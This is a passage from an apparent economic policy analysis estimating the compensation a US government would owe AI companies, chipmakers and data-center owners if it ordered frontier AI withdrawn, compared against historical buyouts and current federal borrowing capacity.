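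The government's case is circular too if it relies on the order alone. If an order could lower the fair price simply by making the business unlawful, no government would ever owe much for a ban. The government therefore needs evidence of danger that existed before the order and that a buyer would have taken into account. It must also explain why it could not have stopped only the dangerous uses. That may be easy for model weights that anyone could copy and misuse, but it is hard for chips and buildings, which also have harmless uses such as weather forecasting.

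Any discount for danger should therefore apply to the AI companies' business value. In scenario A, equipment, buildings and stock account for $285 billion to $570 billion of the market-value bill, and the rest is the value of Anthropic and OpenAI. If a court accepted that half of the two companies' expected income came from uses the government could ban without paying compensation, the bill would be about $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion. If it accepted that all of their expected income did, only the $285 billion to $570 billion would remain.

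### The bill in each scenario

The table below gives the inputs for scenarios A and B in billions of dollars. The low and high figures for data centers, stock and market values come from the earlier estimates.

| Input ($bn) | Unrecovered cost | Market value | Lost profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: data centers and their chips | 200–435 | 200–435 | 200–435 |
| A: unsold and unfinished chips | 8–26 | 85–135 | 85–135 |
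| B: data centers and their chips | 690–1,050 | 690–1,050 | 690–1,050 |
| B: unsold and unfinished chips | 48–64 | 160–175 | 160–175 |
| A or B: Anthropic and OpenAI | 40–145 | 2,500–3,180 | 70–4,240 |

The figures for data centers are the same on all three bases because their book value is close to what they would earn under long contracts. An owner who claimed lost profits at short-term rents would roughly triple the figure. The government should then insist that the AI companies' claims assume the same high rents, since those companies would have paid them.

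Nvidia's unrecovered cost on its unsold chips would be at most $2 billion in scenario A and the full $40 billion in scenario B. Unfinished goods would add $8 billion to $24 billion in either scenario.

The AI companies' unrecovered cost is the roughest input. The low figure, $20 billion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, assumes that each has yet to recover one year of spending on model development. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to development, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and that OpenAI now spends a similar amount on development. The high figure counts everything the two companies would spend in a year at their third-quarter rate, except a non-cash charge at Anthropic. It is too high because sales have already paid for much of that spending.

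Lost profits have the widest range. A skeptical court might award only the profits lost on models already on sale, and Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that developers have little time to profit from each model. Sixteen months of gross profit from current models comes to about $40 billion for Anthropic and, assuming the same margin, $30 billion for OpenAI. A generous court might accept the forecasts behind the share price and use a lower discount rate. For a business growing 6% a year forever, cutting the discount rate from 10% to 9% raises the value by a third, from $3,180 billion to $4,240 billion.

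Adding the inputs for each scenario gives the consolidated estimate:

| Bill ($bn) | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrecovered cost | 250–610 | 780–1,260 | at least 780–1,260 |
| Market value | 2,790–3,750 | 3,350–4,410 | 6,940–12,100 |
| Lost profits | 360–4,810 | 920–5,470 | 3,090–16,130 |

Scenario C costs little more than B if compensation covers only unrecovered costs, because future profits are not a cost owners have incurred. The figure is given as "at least" because it leaves out specialized factories at TSMC and the memory makers, for which there is no estimate. C's market value is the total given earlier for the largest companies. Its high estimate for lost profits is a third higher than that total.

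The low figure for C's lost profits assumes that profits don't grow, which makes them worth ten times their yearly amount. On that basis, Nvidia's data-center business is worth $2,390 billion, a quarter of the three cloud businesses is worth $330 billion, and Meta's AI-related advertising is worth $90 billion. The figure also includes SpaceX's AI business at its low valuation of $210 billion and the current models of Anthropic and OpenAI at $70 billion.

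The low end of each range combines several low assumptions and the high end several high ones, so the extremes are less likely than the middle. The ranges are not statistical confidence intervals. The totals cover only the companies valued earlier. In scenarios A and B, they leave out the frontier businesses of Google, Meta and SpaceX, apart from the equipment those businesses use.

### Which assumptions matter most

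Changing one assumption at a time shows where more research would help.

| Assumption | Scenario | Change in the market-value bill ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for Anthropic's and OpenAI's business value, or only for equipment, buildings and stock | A or B | 2,500–3,180 |
| Value Nvidia's data-center business at 25 times its profit instead of 15 | C | 2,390 |
| Value Anthropic at its December 4 share price instead of its listing price | A, B or C | 680 |
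| Use the low resale values for chips and buildings instead of the high ones | A | 200 |
| Assume that equipment lasts six years instead of three | A | 35 |

In scenario A, whether the government owes compensation for business value affects the bill more than all other factors combined, and that is a question for judges and legislators. The valuation date has the second-largest effect. The $680 billion in the table reflects only a few weeks of ordinary trading, and the fall in a real crisis could be several times larger. In scenario C, the multiple applied to Nvidia's profits has the largest effect.

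The assumed life of the equipment would matter more if the government paid only unrecovered cost. In scenario B, assuming six years instead of three would then add $140 billion to a bill of roughly $1 trillion.

### Three test bills

Three round sums are enough to test what a government could afford.

Scenario B would cost about **$1 trillion** if the government repaid only unrecovered costs. Scenario A would cost roughly the same if the government paid market value for equipment, buildings and stock, and a fifth of market value for Anthropic and OpenAI.

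At $3 trillion, the government could pay full market value in scenario A only near the low end of the range. Paying market value in scenario B would cost at least $350 billion more.

A bill of $10 trillion corresponds to scenario C at market value and is slightly above the middle of the range. Nvidia's shareholders would receive more than half of it if Nvidia's share of the bill matched its share of the low-end estimate, and just under half if it matched its share of the high-end estimate.

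## Comparing the bill with the largest compensation payments in history

The United States produces about $33 trillion a year, and its federal government spends about $7.4 trillion. The test bills of $1 trillion, $3 trillion and $10 trillion equal 3%, 9% and 30% of annual output, or 14%, 41% and 135% of annual federal spending. Few governments have paid owners anything close to these shares. Past payments can also look very large or very small depending on how they are converted into today's money.

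### Converting £20 million from 1833

In 1833, Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and voted £20 million to compensate slave owners. The people they had enslaved, more than 800,000 of them, received nothing. Paying for human beings is nothing like paying for data centers, but this is the clearest large example of a government paying owners to give up something it had decided to ban.

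MeasuringWorth's *What Is Its Relative Value in UK Pounds*, a guide to historical values, uses the same calculation for every conversion:

value today = old sum × (yardstick today ÷ yardstick in the old year)

The choice of yardstick makes a difference of more than 200 times:

| Yardstick | Level in 1833 | Recent level | £20 million becomes | Equivalent for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 1 | 98 | £2.0 billion | about $3 billion |
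| National output | £0.4 billion | £3,000 billion | £150 billion | $1.65 trillion |
| Central government spending | £48.8 million | over £1,137 billion | over £466 billion | $3.0 trillion |

The price conversion comes from *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), a Bank of England working paper that uses August 2022 prices. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) gives £2.4 billion, presumably from a different price index, and about £17 billion if the sum had grown in line with incomes.

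The table puts the payment at about 5% of GDP, an estimate from *Slavery and Britain's industrial revolution*, by Heblich, Redding and Voth. They convert the payment to £107 billion, which implies a British economy of about £2.1 trillion, well below its present size. The 5% is uncertain because nobody compiled national accounts in 1833. A BusinessDay article puts £50 million at 12% of GDP, which would make the £20 million payment 4.8%. *The 2nd largest bailout in British history and its economic effects*, a post on the investment firm blog Bond Vigilantes, equates a deficit of £15.2 million in 1835 with 2.8% of GDP. On that basis the payment was only 3.7% of output, equivalent to $1.2 trillion in the United States today.

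The share of government spending is more certain. HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), a reply to a member of the public, confirms the often-quoted figure of about 40%. Full Fact's total of £48.8 million for government spending in 1833 makes it 41%. For the modern level, the table uses central government revenue for 2025–26, from Chantrill's *UK Gross Domestic Product GDP History*. Britain spends more than it collects, so a conversion based on spending would give somewhat more than £466 billion.

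MeasuringWorth recommends consumer prices for ordinary goods such as tea and haircuts, and finds output most useful for spending that takes up a large part of the economy, as a buyout would. Taxes come out of output, so a payment's share of output is the better guide to whether a country could afford it. Its share of government spending shows how large it was compared with the government's usual spending, but exaggerates the burden where the state was small. Britain's central government spent only about an eighth of national output in 1833, while the US federal government spends more than a fifth, so the same 41% of the budget would take nearly twice as large a share of the American economy.

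### Closures, purchases and rescues

Large payments to owners fall into three groups. In a closure, the government pays people to stop doing something. In a purchase, it buys an industry and keeps it running. In a rescue, it puts money into companies so that they survive. An AI buyout would be a closure, but most of the large payments that people might compare it with were for purchases or rescues.

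| Kind | Payment | Year | Amount | Share of output | Share of budget | Payer and form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | British slave owners | 1833 | £20 million | 5% | 41% | Government; borrowed cash and some government stock |
| Closure | US tobacco quotas | 2004 | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% | Tobacco companies, through a levy; cash over ten years |
| Closure | German lignite power | 2020 | €4.35 billion | 0.1% | 1% | Federal government; cash in installments |
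| Closure | German nuclear power | 2021 | €2.4 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% | Federal government; cash |
| Purchase | British coal | 1947 | £388 million | 3.7% | 9% | Government; mostly stock |
| Purchase | British railways | 1948 | £927 million | 8% | 28% | State transport body; government-guaranteed stock |
| Purchase | All British industries nationalized since 1945 | 1949 | £1,675 million | 14% | 52% | Government and state industries; mostly stock |
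| Rescue | US banks | 2008 | $245 billion | 1.7% | 8% | Treasury; cash for shares |
| Rescue | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2008 | $191 billion | 1.3% | 6% | Treasury; cash for shares |
| Rescue | US pandemic business loans | 2020 | $800 billion | 3.7% | 12% | Federal government; forgivable loans |
| Legal award | Yukos shareholders | 2014 | $50 billion | 2.4% | 13% | Russia; unpaid |

"Budget" means a year's spending by the central or federal government. If a payment was spread over several years, the table compares the total with figures for the year shown. The 1949 row includes coal and the railways.

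### What Britain's slave owners received

According to the historian Nick Draper, quoted in BusinessDay, the commission that handled the owners' claims valued the enslaved people at about £50 million, using market prices from the 1820s. The £20 million paid to the owners was therefore about 40% of the assessed value. The owners also got unpaid labor, because an "apprenticeship" system forced most of the freed people to keep working for them for up to six more years.

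The government borrowed £15 million from investors through a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. It paid the other £5 million in new government stock, which is long-term debt that pays interest. Payments ran from 1835 to 1843, but most of the money seems to have been paid quickly. According to Chantrill's figures, central government spending rose from about £50 million in 1835 to £70 million in 1836, then fell back the next year.

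Anson and Bennett call the sum an unprecedented peacetime addition to the national debt. But the debt was already large because of the Napoleonic Wars. Bond Vigilantes puts it at 155% of GDP in 1835, so even a payment of 5% of GDP would have raised it by only about a thirtieth. The same post attributes a 46% jump in private investment in 1835 and inflation of almost 10% in 1836 to the payout. The investment claim is hard to accept, since the first owners were not paid until August 1835 and lenders had to provide most of the money first.

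Britain finished repaying the debt in 2015. According to HM Treasury, the government had rolled the loan into bonds with no compulsory repayment date, and it redeemed them when it tidied up its old debts. The late date therefore doesn't necessarily show how heavy the burden was, although people often cite it for that purpose. Full Fact adds that investors had chances to cash in before 1927, and that the Treasury has no record of how much of the original loan was left by then.

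### Modern closures have been small

No closure since then comes close in size. In 2004, Congress ended a quota system that had limited American farmers' tobacco sales and supported the price since the 1930s. Quota owners and growers received about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on cigarette makers and other tobacco companies. The buyout ended the valuable privilege of holding a quota, but farmers could go on growing tobacco.

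After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set early closing dates for its nuclear reactors, and its constitutional court later held that the owners deserved compensation for some of their wasted investment and lost output. Four energy companies settled for €2.4 billion in 2021. The largest share, €1.4 billion, went to the Swedish state company Vattenfall, which dropped an international arbitration claim for €4.7 billion as part of the deal. Under a separate law ending coal power by 2038, Germany awarded €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, two operators of lignite mines and power plants.

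These German payments were small partly because the plants were old and the owners had years to earn back their costs. An emergency withdrawal would not give AI companies that time, and most of their equipment is less than two years old. If the United States spent the same share of its output as Germany spent on both settlements, it would pay about $65 billion, less than a tenth of the smallest test bill.

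### Britain's coal and railways

The purchases of the 1940s are the largest payments to owners in the table, and Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains most of the figures. Hansard (1966) gives the railways' compensation as £927,313,593 of British Transport Stock. The coal figures appear to conflict. A Treasury list in Hansard (1970) gives £242 million, while a ministerial answer in Hansard (1973) gives £388 million.

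Both figures are right. The smaller one covers only the stock issued to former coal owners, who also received £67.5 million in cash, for a total of £309.7 million, according to a district-by-district table in Hansard's *Former coal owners compensation*. Hansard's *Nationalisation compensation payments* explains that the remaining £78.4 million was government stock that replaced the debt of the Coal Commission, a public body that already owned the coal in the ground. Using the smaller figure would understate the cost by more than a third.

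Early estimates were also too low. An arbitration set the price of the industry's main assets at £164.7 million. In 1950, the minister could not say how much the owners' other property would add (Hansard, 1950). Payments for that property and various refunds eventually brought the former owners' total to nearly twice the arbitrated sum.

Valuing so many mines and other properties took years. The state took over the mines on January 1, 1947, and by the end of March 1948 it had paid their former owners only £429,468, according to the yearly figures in Hansard (1953). By November 1953 it had paid £203.7 million, about two-thirds of the final amount.

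The railways were quicker because their shares had market prices. The transport minister, Alfred Barnes, promised shareholders government-guaranteed stock equal in value to a set price for their shares, and said they would be free to sell it (Hansard, 1946). In the same exchange, a member of Parliament objected that the Bank of England's shareholders had done better because they had kept their old income. For example, the owner of a £100 railway share that paid £5 a year would get £100 of government stock paying about £3. The income would fall because the government stock was safer.

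Some shareholders considered this close to confiscation. Crompton (1996) examines their argument in *‘A very poor bag of physical assets’*. He judges the terms against the industry's longer-term performance because the Second World War had transformed the railways' finances. A similar dispute could arise over AI, where a shortage of chips has pushed rents well above those in long contracts.

Inflation later reduced the real value of the owners' compensation. The stock paid 3% a year and was due for repayment between 1978 and 1988. By Chantrill's inflation figures, prices rose about two and a half times between 1948 and 1970, so anyone who held the stock throughout that period lost about 60% of its purchasing power. The real cost to taxpayers fell by the same amount.

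By March 1949, compensation paid or due for all the industries Britain had nationalized since 1945 came to about £1.675 billion, according to Hansard (1949). Chantrill puts central government spending that year at £3.21 billion, or 26.4% of output, which implies output of about £12.2 billion. The compensation was therefore about 14% of output. The same share of American output today would be $4.5 trillion.

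Yet interest on the compensation stock was only £51 million in 1950, or 0.4% of output, according to Hansard's *Nationalised industries interest payments*. The industries were supposed to pay it from their own sales, but the railways were losing money by the 1960s, and under a 1962 law the Treasury took over their stock and its interest (Hansard, 1967). From then on, taxpayers were paying for an asset that no longer covered its own cost, as they would be from the first day of an AI withdrawal.

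These precedents are also old. *Labour's nationalisation policy*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis of the British party's 2019 plans, describes nationalizations of comparable scale as "almost unheard of" in advanced Western economies over the previous half century.

### Why rescues mislead

The American rescues of 2008 are more familiar, and their sums were closer to the test bills in dollar terms. The best-known figure, $700 billion, was the limit Congress set on spending under the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The program put about $245 billion into banks, mostly in exchange for shares, and the Treasury got back about $275 billion. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew $191 billion from the Treasury and have paid it about $301 billion in dividends.

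Governments got the money back because the companies kept operating. Suppose a government puts $100 into a bank and receives $112 two years later. At a discount rate of 10%, the repayment is worth $93 today, so the rescue costs $7, plus an amount for the risk that the bank might have failed. If the same government pays an AI company $100 for a business that has closed, the cost is the full $100. The compensation bill already deducts the salvage value that owners keep, so the government has nothing left to recover.

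The pandemic loans are a better comparison than the bank rescue. Under the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 and 2021, the government lent small businesses about $800 billion, or about $1 trillion in today's dollars, and then forgave more than 90% of it. But many of the recipients stayed open and went on paying wages and taxes, which a closed AI company would not do.

The program also shows how fast a government can pay. Its first $349 billion ran out in thirteen days. Most borrowers could claim two and a half times their average monthly payroll, which they could calculate from their own records. Britain's coal officials, by contrast, had to value each owner's property. A formula based on cost or a past share price could make AI compensation similarly fast, though it would overpay some owners and underpay others.

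### The largest legal award

A court or tribunal could also order a government to pay compensation it had not planned for. In 2014, a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion, the largest arbitration award on record, to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up through tax demands and forced sales. The shareholders had asked for $114 billion.

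A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property abroad.

In dollars, the Yukos award is a twentieth of the smallest test bill, $1 trillion. But the award was large relative to Russian output in 2014, and the same share of US output would be about $800 billion. A $1 trillion claim by AI's owners would therefore be somewhat larger than Yukos relative to the economy. The award is a precedent for a tribunal setting such a sum, but not for a government paying it.

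### Which test bills have a precedent

The $1 trillion bill has several precedents. At 3% of output, it is smaller than the payments to British slave owners, coal owners and railway shareholders, and the pandemic loans. In today's prices, the pandemic loans match it. As a share of the budget, it is somewhat larger than the pandemic loans but well below the payments of 1833 and 1948. But only the 1833 payment, to slave owners, compensated owners for ending an activity.

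A $3 trillion buyout would take 41% of a year's federal spending, the same share of the budget as the 1833 payment, but nearly twice that payment's share of output. Compensation for the railways was slightly smaller than the buyout as a share of output, at 8%. Britain's nationalizations together were larger on both measures, but they gave the state working industries and spread the transactions over several years. A closure costing $3 trillion would therefore have a precedent only as a share of the budget, which is a weaker test of what a country can afford than share of output.

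A government could keep the bill within 5% of output, the share Britain paid in 1833, by also paying only 40% of assessed value. In scenario A, 40% of the market-value bill is $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and 5% of American output is $1.65 trillion. But unlike the slave owners, AI's owners would get no unpaid labor to make up the difference, and an American court that found a taking would normally require full market value.

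No payment in the table comes near $10 trillion. That sum is 30% of output, more than twice the share that Britain paid for all its nationalized industries, and it exceeds a year of federal spending. Governments have increased their spending by that much only for war. According to Chantrill's figures, British central government spending rose from 16% of output in 1939 to 46% in 1941, an increase of 30 percentage points, but that money paid for weapons, supplies and soldiers rather than compensation to owners of businesses the state had shut.

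## Testing whether a government could pay

Whether the United States could pay today depends on its fiscal capacity, which is how much more it can borrow or tax without losing control of its debt or interest costs. A $1 trillion buyout would equal half of what the federal government already borrows in a year. A $10 trillion buyout would push a single year's borrowing, as a share of economic output, above its Second World War peak.

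### Where the budget stands

The federal government collected $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Treasury figures reported in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026).

| Fiscal year 2026 | Amount ($bn) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 32,000 | 100% |
| Receipts | 5,400 | 17% |
| Spending | 7,400 | 23% |
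| Deficit | 1,990 | 6.2% |
| Debt held by the public | 32,000 | 100% |
| Net interest | 1,050 | 3.2% |

Debt held by the public leaves out what the government owes its own trust funds, such as Social Security. Including those debts brings the total to $40 trillion. The table shows average output for the fiscal year. The calculations below use $33 trillion, the approximate level of output in late 2026.

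The deficit is large for a year without a war or a recession. Relative to output, it has been as high or higher in only eight other years since 1946 (Pringle, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, 2026). The new fiscal year began with a $404 billion deficit in October, a record for that month. But some of November's benefit payments were made in October, and without them the deficit would have been $285 billion (Reuters, *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, 2026).

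Borrowing has also become expensive. A bond's yield is the yearly return investors get at its current price. On December 3, 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026) put the ten-year Treasury yield about a percentage point above what the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget forecaster, had predicted in February. The thirty-year yield was 5.295% on November 23, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

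### Three calculations for each test bill

If the government borrows the whole bill, its debt-to-output ratio rises by the bill divided by output, and its annual interest rises by the bill multiplied by the yield. Each trillion dollars borrowed adds $45 billion a year in interest at 4.5%, or $50 billion at the 5% the government had to pay in late 2026.

The government never has to repay the debt in full, so long as it stops the debt from growing faster than the economy. The lasting tax rise or spending cut this takes is roughly:

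lasting budget change = (interest rate − growth rate) × added debt ratio

The debt projections in CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) imply that output will grow 3.9% a year, including inflation, until 2036. A debt of $1,000 billion at 5% becomes $1,050 billion after a year. Because output has grown by 3.9%, the debt could reach $1,039 billion without becoming a larger share of output. To keep it to that, the government has to find $11 billion in the first year, and an amount that rises with output after that.

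| | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added debt, share of output | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Yearly interest at 4.5% ($bn) | 45 | 135 | 450 |
| Yearly interest at 5% ($bn) | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Yearly interest at 6% ($bn) | 60 | 180 | 600 |
| Lasting budget change at 5% ($bn a year) | 11 | 33 | 110 |
| Lasting budget change at 6% ($bn a year) | 21 | 63 | 210 |

At 5% interest, a lasting tax rise or spending cut of only 2% of federal receipts would stop the debt from even the largest buyout from growing as a share of output. But the rest of the federal debt is already growing faster than the economy. With growth of 3.9%, a debt of 100% of output stays at that level only if the deficit is no more than 3.9% of output. The actual deficit is 6.2%, so the government would have to cut it by about $760 billion a year to stabilize the debt even without a buyout.

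A withdrawal could also lower the growth rate in the formula. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as companies adopt generative AI. If losing frontier AI cut annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, holding the existing debt steady would cost another $33 billion a year, the same as the lasting cost of the $3 trillion bill.

### If yields rise by a point

A one-point rise in yields adds $10 billion a year to the interest on each trillion dollars of the bill, but it adds much more to the interest on the government's other borrowing. Within twelve months, the government has to refinance over $10 trillion of maturing debt at current yields and borrow another $2 trillion for the ordinary deficit. One extra point on that $12 trillion costs $120 billion a year, more than twice the interest on the $1 trillion bill.

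The cost keeps growing as more old debt matures. If rates stay one percentage point above CBO's forecast until 2036, they will add $3.5 trillion to the debt, more than the middle test bill, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* (2026). Yields were already about a point above that forecast in December, so a further rise would add to that gap. If rates average 1.5 points above the forecast, the added deficits reach $6 trillion and debt reaches 133% of output by 2036, according to the committee's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). The committee campaigns for lower deficits, but the deficit figures are CBO's.

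The bill would itself raise yields, though probably by less than a point. In Senate testimony, Gimbel (2026) cited an estimate by Yale's Budget Lab that policies adding about 49 percentage points to the debt ratio had raised long-term yields by 0.97 points. At that rate, the three bills would raise yields by 0.06, 0.18 and 0.6 points. CBO's forecasts imply that each tenth of a point adds $387 billion to deficits over the decade, so the higher yields would add about $230 billion, $700 billion and $2.3 trillion, or nearly a quarter of each bill. However, those policies took effect over several years, and investors who had to buy the debt within weeks would probably demand a larger rise at first.

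### How much debt the United States can bear

Economists disagree about how much a government can borrow, mainly because they disagree about future interest rates and growth. In 2019 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued that public debt may cost taxpayers little when interest rates are below the growth rate. The government can then borrow to pay the interest, and the added debt still shrinks relative to output.

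In 2026, the average interest rate on federal debt was 3.53%, well below the economy's growth rate of about 6% including inflation. But the government now pays about 5% on new debt, and CBO's forecasts imply growth of only 3.9%. The average rate will move toward 5% as old debt matures and is replaced.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the country can grow its way out of the debt if growth reaches 3% a year after inflation. With 2% inflation, output would then grow 5% a year in dollars, equal to the interest rate on new debt. But the government also runs a primary deficit (the deficit before interest) of about 2.9% of output, which would add that much to the debt ratio every year. Bessent's plan works only if faster growth also brings in enough tax revenue to close most of the primary deficit.

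In 2020, Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers proposed a different test, which was to keep real interest payments (interest minus the amount inflation takes off the value of the debt) below about 2% of output. The United States easily passed in 2026, because inflation of about 4% reduced the debt's real value by more than the government paid in interest. If inflation returned to 2% and the government came to pay 5% interest on all its debt, real interest payments would be 3% of output without a buyout, 3.3% with a $3 trillion buyout and 3.9% with a $10 trillion buyout.

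The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2023 that investors would stop lending on reasonable terms once U.S. debt reached about 200% of output. *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects debt to reach 175% of output by 2056, or 222% if interest rates are a percentage point higher. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* projects about 172% for 2055, up from 156% in its estimate a year earlier.

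A buyout would push federal debt up faster than CBO forecasts. A $1 trillion buyout would immediately raise debt to 103% of output, a level CBO expects by about 2028. A $3 trillion buyout would raise it to 109%, slightly above the 108% that CBO forecasts for 2030, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). A $10 trillion buyout would raise it to 130%, which CBO does not expect until about 2040.

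*Treasury yields are already blowing up the CBO's long-term forecasts*, by Ma (2026), describes experts who used to play down the debt and have started to worry. Yet a debt ratio alone is a poor predictor of a crisis. Japan has borrowed more than 200% of its output and for many years paid almost no interest. Britain's bond market broke down in 2022, when its debt was about 100% of output.

### Affordable over thirty years, hard to raise in one

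A government that borrowed $3 trillion at 5% and repaid it in equal annual payments over thirty years would pay $195 billion a year. That is 0.6% of output in the first year and, if the economy grows as CBO expects, 0.2% in the last. But investors would have to lend the whole $3 trillion at the start. Raising the money through taxes in one year instead would mean increasing federal taxes by more than half.

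The government's borrowing in one year would rise from about $2 trillion to $5 trillion, or 15% of output. That is close to the 14.7% it borrowed in 2020, by the figures in CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). It would borrow 9% of output with the $1 trillion bill and 36% with the $10 trillion bill. The wartime peak was about 30%, in 1943, when rationing left households with little to do with their money except lend it to the government.

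Short-term debt is the easiest to sell quickly, because money-market funds and companies hold it in place of cash. The Treasury already relies on it more, and in the summer of 2026 issued short-term debt to buy back long-term bonds. A JPMorgan researcher quoted by Pringle compared this to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". If the government funded a $3 trillion purchase with debt lasting less than a year and rates then rose by a percentage point, its yearly interest bill would rise by $30 billion within months. Thirty-year bonds would avoid that risk, but far fewer investors want them at short notice.

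AI's former owners would receive $3 trillion and reinvest much of it in financial markets, including in government bonds, so the buyout would not use up $3 trillion of the world's savings. But the Treasury would have to sell the bonds before the owners had received the money to buy them, and people who chose to hold AI shares might want a higher yield before they would hold bonds. Paying the owners in bonds would avoid the first problem.

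### Spring 2020 and September 2022

The United States borrowed $2.75 trillion from private investors between April and June 2020, close to the full $3 trillion test bill. Most of it was short-term debt, and ten-year yields stayed below 1%. Over fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the government's borrowing exceeded the 2019 rate by a total of about 17% of a year's output, nearly twice what a $3 trillion bill would add.

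The US government's pandemic borrowing nearly went wrong at the start. In March 2020, investors who needed cash sold even Treasury bonds, and the ten-year yield doubled in nine days to about 1.2%. The Federal Reserve then bought over $1 trillion of Treasury debt in four weeks and cut short-term interest rates almost to zero. Households that could not go out or travel saved more, and much of that saving ended up in government debt.

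Britain had a crisis over a much smaller sum. On September 23, 2022, the government announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, just under 2% of output, without saying how it would pay for them or publishing a forecast from its independent budget office. Yields on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days. Many pension funds had borrowed against their government bonds, and when bond prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds raised the cash by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England promised to buy long-term bonds for a little over two weeks. It bought £19 billion, less than 1% of output, and yields fell. The government reversed most of the tax cuts within a month.

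| | United States, early 2020 | Britain, September 2022 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra borrowing, share of output | 10% in the first year | 2% every year | 3%, 9% or 30%, once |
| Ten-year yield beforehand | about 1% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Inflation | about 2% | about 10% | about 4% |
| Central bank | Cutting rates and buying bonds | Raising rates and about to sell bonds | Expected to raise rates |

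Conditions in December 2026 look more like Britain's than like those of 2020. In *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, Tiarsmith (2026) describes a Federal Reserve preparing to raise rates, whereas CBO had expected it to cut them in 2026. However, Britain's tax cuts would have added to the debt every year, whereas a buyout is a single payment. Investors around the world also hold dollars as a reserve, which gives the United States more buyers for its debt than Britain had.

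Britain's crisis shows that borrowed money can turn a modest fall in bond prices into a much steeper one. The American equivalent of Britain's pension funds is probably the hedge funds that buy Treasury bonds with large amounts of borrowed money. If those funds lost heavily on AI shares in the week of the order, they might have to sell their bonds just as the Treasury was trying to sell more.

### What the withdrawal would do to tax receipts and lenders

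The withdrawal would damage the budget in the same months that the bill came due. The best evidence on tax revenue comes from capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares and other assets. Americans paid about $127 billion in tax on these gains in 2000 and $66 billion in 2001, after the internet bubble burst. They paid $137 billion in 2007 and $69 billion in 2008. Both times, receipts roughly halved in a year and fell further the next.

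At those two peaks, the tax raised roughly 1% of output, which would be $330 billion today. Halving that revenue would cost about $165 billion in the first year. The loss could be larger, because share prices have risen a great deal and CBO raised its revenue forecast in February 2026 partly because of expected capital gains.

Lower investment and spending would also reduce tax receipts. Furman estimates that data-center construction and rising AI share prices had together raised output by about 0.6%, or $200 billion. If all of that disappeared and the government lost tax at its average rate of 17%, receipts would fall by $34 billion. Ramzanali cites a much larger effect, with AI-related investment accounting for over 90% of economic growth in the first half of 2025. The two estimates differ mainly because much of the equipment is imported, and spending on imports doesn't add to domestic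 output.

A buyout would reduce the corporate taxes Nvidia pays and increase those the hyperscalers pay. If Nvidia's data-center business pays 15% of its profits in US tax, the government would lose about $42 billion a year without that business. But since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately. The five hyperscalers spent $408 billion on AI equipment in 2026, so the deduction was worth up to $86 billion to them at the 21% corporate rate. They would lose it if they stopped buying.

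The government would also recover some of the compensation as tax. If taxable American owners made $1 trillion of gains on the payout, they would owe up to $238 billion at the top federal rate of 23.8%. However, Congress could exempt the gains, or the law might let owners defer the tax by reinvesting.

Before these offsets, the government would lose about $240 billion in the first year from lower capital-gains tax, slower growth and lost taxes from Nvidia. The budget could absorb that, but a financial crisis would be far more expensive. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. The largest companies' AI businesses are worth $7 trillion to $12 trillion by the earlier estimate, so a $20 trillion loss would have to spread well beyond AI. Compensation for the owners of AI businesses would not cover people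 whose bank or retail shares fell in the panic.

The damage is most likely to spread through lenders, but nobody has a reliable total for AI lending. Suppose lenders had financed $400 billion of AI data centers and lost 40% of it, the same share the bank lost in the server example. They would lose $160 billion, less than the total of bad housing assets that set off the crisis of 2007–2008. Compensation would prevent much of the loss if it came promptly, but a lender could fail while waiting for a payment that everyone agrees it will receive.

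The deficit rose from 1.1% of output in 2007 to 9.8% in 2009, as taxes fell and the government spent more on benefits, rescues and stimulus. The same rise today would add about $2.9 trillion a year to borrowing, almost as much as the middle test bill. CBO's usual stress tests are much milder. The worst of the four unfavorable scenarios in its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* adds $379 billion to deficits over ten years.

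| Borrowing in one year, share of output | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deficit plus the bill | 9% | 15% | 36% |
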